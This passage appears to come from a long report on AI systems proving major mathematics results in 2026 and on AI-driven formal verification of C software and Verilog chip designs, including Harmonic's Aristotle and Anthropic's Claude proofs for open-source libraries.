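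Three months later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether smooth motion must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where a quantity such as speed grows without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a singularity can form in finite time, and the company published the proof with a Lean version.

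In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000 at once. They worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

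If the effort had run at full size for the whole period, it would have used 880,000 agent-hours, nearly 37,000 times the 24 agent-hours of a single agent running for a day. This overstates the difference from an Aristotle job, because the effort started smaller and Aristotle may run many searches in parallel. But it shows why the running time of one job is a poor measure of the work behind a proof.

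The agents also divided the work more elaborately than a single long job would. According to OpenAI's account, summarized in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), groups explored different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex combined insights from different groups. A partial result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, went back into the search.

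People still chose which problems to try. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved, then tried its new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems.

The source of the work's direction is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year working with Alpöge on closely related problems, partly using Codex. Buckmaster said OpenAI's effort began only after information about their work had reached the company, but said this was not an accusation. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it harder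 to say how much the agents chose the approach themselves.

#### Two results in November

On 23 November Anthropic and, within hours, OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP is roughly the class of easy calculations, and VNP is a larger class that includes some apparently hard ones. The proofs show that the permanent of a square table of numbers, a calculation in VNP, is not in VP.

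For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Larger tables have many more products, with six for three rows and about 2.4 quintillion for 20. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, and repeating this soon produces a table whose determinant is easy to read off, so 20 rows need only a few thousand operations. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because the same step changes it. The proofs establish that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many experts saw this as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, the best-known question in computer science.

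The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three days earlier and had much more human involvement. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That would make the proof a C on the autonomy scale, though its significance is surely a 4.

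In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasts the claimed proof with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. The most important result of the year was thus less autonomous than hundreds of others. This is a problem for any claim to autonomy based on hours without supervision. A system can run alone for a day on a question that people have chosen, stated and divided into lemmas, yet do less of the thinking than a system whose every answer is read by an expert.

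By the autumn, Aristotle's 24 hours no longer stood out, even for Lean work. After the Navier–Stokes agents found their proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify it. But Aristotle was still free, and few mathematicians could pay for thousands of agents.

### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

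Solving a hard problem used to be a good proxy for understanding it, because people could rarely do the first without the second. A mathematician who spent years on a conjecture usually developed new concepts and could teach them. The Riemann proof has not given mathematicians that understanding. It has no accompanying paper, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary language would run to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages but later said that figure was a joke.

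Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes two views of progress. On the "checklist" view, mathematics advances when someone proves another item on a list of major problems. On the other view, mathematics is open-ended, and its aims can change with human purposes and experience. Harmonic's word "mathematician" fits only the checklist view, because a user has to supply Aristotle's list. *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) adds that people have a practical reason to keep choosing the questions, because computing power and people's time to check and understand the answers are both limited.

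There is also a good case for the other side, because mathematicians chose the famous problems and attached prizes to them, so a company that solves them is meeting a standard the profession set. Even a proof that nobody yet understands shows that a statement is true, so mathematicians can stop looking for a counterexample and study the proof. For example, in October OpenAI announced a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a long-suspected obstacle in the theory of primes, do not exist. William Banks and Bryce Kerr soon wrote papers explaining and simplifying it.

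AI proofs are not always obscure. The three mathematicians who had worked on eigenweights preferred an AI system's solution for one family to their own and used it in their paper. In another project, Aletheia supplied the strategy, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs. Nathanson similarly learned from Aristotle's proofs while working on h-bases. In these cases AI contributed to understanding, but a person had to read and develop its output.

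The medallists' objection is therefore stronger against proofs released without an explanation than against AI proofs in general. It partly applies to Aristotle, because the system can draft papers but its Lean proofs are often hard to follow.

#### Who gets the credit

The same disagreement affects authorship. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

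Only people signed the Aletheia papers, even where the AI had done enough to merit co-authorship by traditional standards. Feng and colleagues explain that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work, and they think only a human can bear that responsibility. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without attribution.

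In First Proof, for example, several systems solved one problem by adapting a human proof from an earlier paper. In places they copied its phrases line by line and reused its notation, but they never cited it. Lean would have accepted a formal version of that argument despite the missing citation.

Anthropic separates credit from responsibility. The August paper attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, while Furman and Alpöge "take responsibility for its communication". Readers can see who did what, which a list of human authors may not show. But Furman and Alpöge are also answerable for a paper whose central ideas were not theirs, and critics can reasonably ask whether the two could have caught a missing citation.

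Accountability is a good reason to leave an AI system off a paper's list of authors, however much of the mathematics the system did. The paper on eigenweights, for example, has only human authors but received an A for autonomy.

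## The turn to software and chip verification in October 2026

On 27 October 2026, seven months after launching Aristotle Agent, Harmonic began selling Aristotle as a way to check computer programs and chips. Aristotle can now verify software written in C, which is used for much of the low-level code in operating systems and devices, and circuits designed in Verilog, one of the main languages for describing chips. Harmonic still offers it for mathematics, but the company's website lists mathematics last, after software and hardware.

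Customers pay for what they use, with no licence or per-person fee. An engineer can sign up and start with one project, while larger companies can negotiate terms and run Aristotle on their own computers or in a private cloud. Harmonic did not disclose a price, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026). It also hasn't made clear what happened to the free access that Tenev announced "for now" in March. The pricing on its product page includes no exception for mathematicians.

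Harmonic says it made the move because AI agents now write code faster than teams can review it, while formal verification has been slow, costly and limited to specialists. Achim called mathematical verification "a new way to identify defects and vulnerabilities." When Harmonic announced its VERINA result in 2025, it said it had expected from its early days that strong mathematical reasoning would carry over to software engineering.

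Harmonic probably had a commercial reason too. General-purpose models had overtaken Aristotle on ProofBench, and mathematicians had been using it for free. Chip companies already pay for verification because mistakes are very expensive to fix after manufacture.

### How Aristotle checks a program

Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, describes three stages:

1. **Translation.** A compiler turns the code into Lean. This compiler is fixed software with no AI in it, so the same code always produces the same Lean. It also turns any assertions in the code, which are conditions that the programmer expects to hold at a certain point, into theorems. If the user describes a property in English instead, AI writes the theorem.
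2. **Proof.** Aristotle searches for a proof, and Lean checks every step.
3. **Result.** Aristotle marks each property as proved, refuted or unresolved. A proved property comes with a list of the assumptions behind it, and a refuted one with a counterexample that the user can run on the original code.

Aristotle also suggests properties that users haven't specified and tries to prove them, according to Antipov's (2026) report on a Russian security news site, *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер*. A team can store the verified properties with its code and repeat the analysis after each change.

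The fixed compiler solves a problem that arises when a language model writes both the formal model of the code and the proofs about it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the formal model. If a language model writes the formal model, it may leave out the detail that causes a bug. Harmonic's compiler can still contain mistakes, but people can test it once and reuse it for every program.

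#### Separation logic

C programs are hard to reason about because they work directly with memory addresses, called pointers, and two pointers can refer to the same place. Suppose p and q both point to cells that contain 5, and the program writes 6 to the cell at p. The cell at q now contains 6 if it is the same cell, and still contains 5 otherwise.

Harmonic's compiler deals with this by using separation logic, which adds a special kind of "and", written ∗, to ordinary logic. The statement

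p ↦ 5 ∗ q ↦ 5

means that the memory splits into two parts that do not overlap. One part has a 5 at address p, and the other has a 5 at address q. After the program writes 6 at p, the result must be

p ↦ 6 ∗ q ↦ 5

The general principle is the frame rule. Let P describe the memory that a piece of code C needs before it runs, and let Q describe the same memory afterwards. If C takes P to Q, then for any separate memory R,

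C takes P ∗ R to Q ∗ R

as long as C doesn't change any variables that R mentions. In other words, whatever the code does not touch stays the same. This lets a prover verify a small function once and use the result anywhere in a large program, without checking the rest of the memory again.

Separation logic also requires code to have permission to access every memory cell it reads or writes. If the starting assumptions give a function access to only ten bytes, a function that might read an eleventh can't be proved correct.

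#### The Heartbleed example

Harmonic illustrates the process with Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. A computer could check that a connection still worked by sending a short message, which the computer at the other end would send back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL used that number without checking it.

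A much simplified version of the faulty code looks like this:

```
int reply(unsigned char *req, int len, unsigned char *resp) {
  int n = 256 * req[0] + req[1];
  resp[0] = req[0];
  resp[1] = req[1];
  memcpy(resp + 2, req + 2, n);
  return n + 2;
}
```

Here `req` is the address of the request and `len` is its true length. The first two bytes of the request give the claimed length of the message, which the code stores as `n`. The function copies those two bytes and then `n` more to the response at `resp`, and returns the length of the response.

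A normal request might contain the word "hello" and give its length as 5 bytes. The request and response are then both 7 bytes long. An attacker can send the same word but claim it is 500 bytes long. The request is still 7 bytes long, but the response is 502. After "hello", the response contains 495 bytes of whatever was next to the request in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

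The property in Harmonic's example is "The response is never longer than the request." For this code, this means n + 2 ≤ len for every possible request. The faulty code can't satisfy the property because the sender chooses `n` freely and the code never checks `n` against `len`. The 7-byte request in which the sender claims 500 bytes is a counterexample.

One extra line after the calculation of `n` is enough to make the property true:

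```
  if (n + 2 > len) return 0;
```

The proof now has two cases. In the first, the function returns 0, and no request is shorter than 0. In the second, the function continues, and n + 2 ≤ len.

The function still has a bug. If a request is one byte long, calculating `n` reads a byte past its end. The length property still holds because the function then returns 0. Separation logic exposes the bug because, under the starting assumptions, the function is allowed to access only `len` bytes at `req`, so it can't read the second byte unless `len` is at least 2. Adding a second check before the calculation fixes the bug.

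For the same reason, a separation logic proof of the original code would fail even if nobody had thought of the length property. The copying step reads `n` bytes from memory where the function may have permission to read far fewer.

#### Circuits

A Verilog design describes how a circuit's stored values change with each tick of its clock. Harmonic says Aristotle can prove safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens, such as two parts of a chip writing to the same memory cell at once. It says Aristotle can also prove liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as every request for data getting an answer.

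Induction is a natural way to prove a safety property. It's enough to show that the property holds when the circuit starts and that, if it holds at one tick, it also holds at the next. The proof then covers every tick, whereas a simulation covers only the ticks and inputs that someone has run.

### The first cases

#### A fusion laboratory

The best outside evidence comes from the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego, which studies plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a magnetic chamber. According to a Reuters story published by KSL, Aristotle took four hours to rebuild part of the reactor's control software from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. Harmonic and the laboratory have both described the work. Researchers from General Atomics, which runs DIII-D, did so in an abstract for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop in November.

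According to EconoTimes's summary of the abstract, the part Aristotle rebuilt was C code for calculating "attachment fractions", presumably a measure of how much the plasma touches the chamber's surfaces. Aristotle then wrote a Verilog version to run faster on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. On its first attempt, it proved that the two versions produce exactly the same bits.

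That proof rules out mistakes in converting the calculation from C to Verilog, which matters when the two may run side by side. But it does not show that either version matches the research paper, because both could contain the same error if Aristotle had misread a formula. Mitchell Clark of DIII-D says Aristotle "reproduced" an algorithm from the existing control system and verified the safety of the C code. A proof that the new C code always agrees with the old code would be stronger evidence, but neither Clark's statement nor the news reports mention one.

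Separately, Aristotle examined Verilog that DIII-D was already using in an instrument that measures plasma with laser light. It found several rare errors, which the researchers say could have taken days to find by hand. This may be the more impressive result, since people had missed the errors in a design they were using.

#### A chip company

At the chip company Tensordyne, Aristotle found bugs that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles, in what Harmonic calls the company's "hardest block". A chip running at a billion cycles per second reaches that point in about a tenth of a millisecond, so such bugs could affect ordinary use. They are hard to find by simulation because they may need a particular sequence of inputs, and even a circuit with a single on-off input has 2¹¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length.

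In a testimonial on Harmonic's sales page, Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, calls the product "nearly fire-and-forget" and says it also compares written specifications with the design and points out ambiguities. The testimonial is promotional, but Ko does the kind of work the product is for.

#### LibTomMath

The third case is LibTomMath, a C library for calculating with very large whole numbers. The programming language Tcl uses it, and so does Dropbear, a program for logging in to other computers securely. Harmonic says Aristotle fixed three bugs and made modular exponentiation 31% to 38% faster. This operation raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by another number. For example, 3⁵ is 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Encryption software does this with numbers hundreds of digits long.

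Verification is particularly useful for this kind of change because programmers often hesitate to speed up old, reliable code for fear of breaking it in some rare case. A proof that the old and new versions both meet the same specification for every input largely removes that risk. But the proof doesn't cover speed, which Harmonic measured in its own tests. It also doesn't rule out a timing leak, in which an attacker learns part of a secret key from how long a calculation takes.

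Antipov notes that none of these results had been through an independent comparative evaluation. They show that Aristotle can find bugs in real projects, but not how often it succeeds or whether another tool would have done as well.

Reuters also reported that researchers "recently used the technology" to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language many websites use. "The technology" probably means AI in general, since the previous sentence ends with AI's growing use in detecting software flaws. Harmonic's product page does not list PHP among its cases, so there is no good reason to credit Aristotle with finding those bugs.

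### What a proof about code leaves out

The Heartbleed property, for example, is an incomplete specification. A function that never answers satisfies it, because an empty response is never longer than the request. So does a function that returns 7 bytes of another user's password in response to a 7-byte request. To exclude these functions, the user needs another property, such as one requiring the response to every valid request to repeat the request's message exactly.

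As with mathematics, someone also has to check that a theorem written by AI means the same thing as the English. If Aristotle suggests properties by inferring the code's purpose from the code itself, it may also treat a mistake as intentional. For example, if a shop's software should round a discount up to the next cent but rounds it down, Aristotle could prove that the discount rounds down, but only someone who knows the shop's rules would see the problem.

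The other gap is between the real program and its Lean version. Consider a function that averages two whole numbers:

```
int average(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

On most computers, a C `int` can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If `a` and `b` are both 1.5 billion, their sum exceeds that limit, and the C standard doesn't define what happens next (this is called undefined behaviour). Whole numbers in Lean have no upper limit. If the compiler translated `int` as an ordinary Lean integer, Lean would accept a valid proof that the average always lies between `a` and `b`, even though the C program could return a wrong answer.

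Harmonic's compiler presumably handles this example, because finding undefined behaviour is one of the product's main purposes. It's less clear how much undefined behaviour the compiler covers. Harmonic invites customers to prove that their code has none, while EconoTimes reports that the checks include "some forms" of it.

Even with a perfect translation into Lean, the proof would not cover the ordinary C compiler, which turns the source code into the instructions that a processor runs. A bug in that compiler can make a verified program misbehave. Verilog designs have a similar gap, since other software turns them into the layout used to manufacture the chip.

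Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026) that two of Lean's independent proof checkers are now formally verified. But extra checkers don't help with either gap, because they all check the same theorem about the same model.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Five days before Harmonic's announcement, Anthropic published a much larger verification project. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers, working with the formal-methods company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A competitor with a general-purpose model had therefore reached Harmonic's new market first.

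The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. It can find many bugs but can't prove that none are left, because there are too many possible inputs to try. There are about 18 quintillion possible files of just 8 bytes.

Anthropic turned these existing tests into theorems. Each test already had an entry point, where the fuzzer passes data to the library, and an expected outcome, that the program finishes normally. The theorem is that the program does so for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the theorems for 239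 entry points and that the work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 processor instructions typically has a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. No team of people would write this much by hand for routine software, and formal verification had been "too expensive for almost everyone" (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

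Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

#### Compiled code and its limits

Anthropic's theorems are about compiled programs, while Harmonic's are about source code. Claude has to prove that the compiler's output is safe, so a bug in the C compiler would show up in Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic's method can also work for languages other than C.

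Anthropic's proofs also have gaps, which the company described when it published them. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Each program runs as a single thread and contains all the code it needs, so the proofs don't cover bugs that come from running several threads at once or loading other libraries at run time. They also don't cover faulty hardware or ways of using a library that its fuzz tests don't exercise.

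The proof does not directly apply to the same library compiled for x86 or ARM chips, which most personal computers and servers use, because the compiled instructions are different. A proof about C source code is more portable, since it holds on any machine whose compiler and settings match the proof's assumptions.

Claude could not prove some of the targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and has invited others to check them. This makes the project easier to assess than Harmonic's three cases, although Anthropic, like Harmonic, was reporting on its own model.

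Proving that a program doesn't crash also doesn't show that its output is correct. An image library could turn every photograph upside down without crashing. Anthropic went further in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method for compressing data, follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of the language.

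But Python's behaviour is largely defined by what its standard interpreter does, so that description could itself be wrong, and even a finished proof would not reveal the error. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all known special cases.

### A specialized prover in a crowded market

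Harmonic's central argument is that customers don't have to trust the AI because Lean checks its work. That checking also makes Aristotle easier to replace. Once a company has a translation of its code and a list of theorems, a proof from Claude is as good as one from Aristotle, and the company can choose whichever is cheaper or faster.

Anthropic's project also suggests that much software verification depends more on persistence than on mathematical insight. Proving that thousands of instructions never touch the wrong memory takes many small steps, most of them similar. The VeriContest results in October showed that general-purpose models had already become very good at this kind of work.

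Aristotle is more likely to have an advantage when a program's correctness depends on real mathematics. Verifying LibTomMath's exponentiation requires facts about remainders and large powers, many of which Lean users can take from Mathlib. Aristotle had also done well earlier in the year when a proof needed background theory that Mathlib lacked. But such programs are a small part of all software, and nobody has published a direct comparison of Aristotle with the latest general-purpose models on them.

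The software around the prover may be worth more to Harmonic than the prover itself. Customers get a ready-made translation from C and Verilog, counterexamples they can run, checks after every change, and the option of keeping their code in-house. Anthropic and Theorem's work on compiled programs was a research project, not a service engineers can sign up for, and it did not cover chip designs.

Other companies can build such tools too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete compiled Linux program for x86 processors. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof by combining leading AI models with expert guidance, and they plan to make the method reusable. A team with verification experience can now use a general-purpose model for the proofs, so Harmonic competes with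 such teams as well as with other companies that train mathematical provers.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, and names Harmonic's product and Theorem's work with Anthropic as early signs of its economic value. But hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't make Keles much more confident in it, because people use the phrase for very different things and such systems can still have bugs. The list of properties and assumptions that Aristotle returns is therefore at least as important to a buyer as the word "proved".
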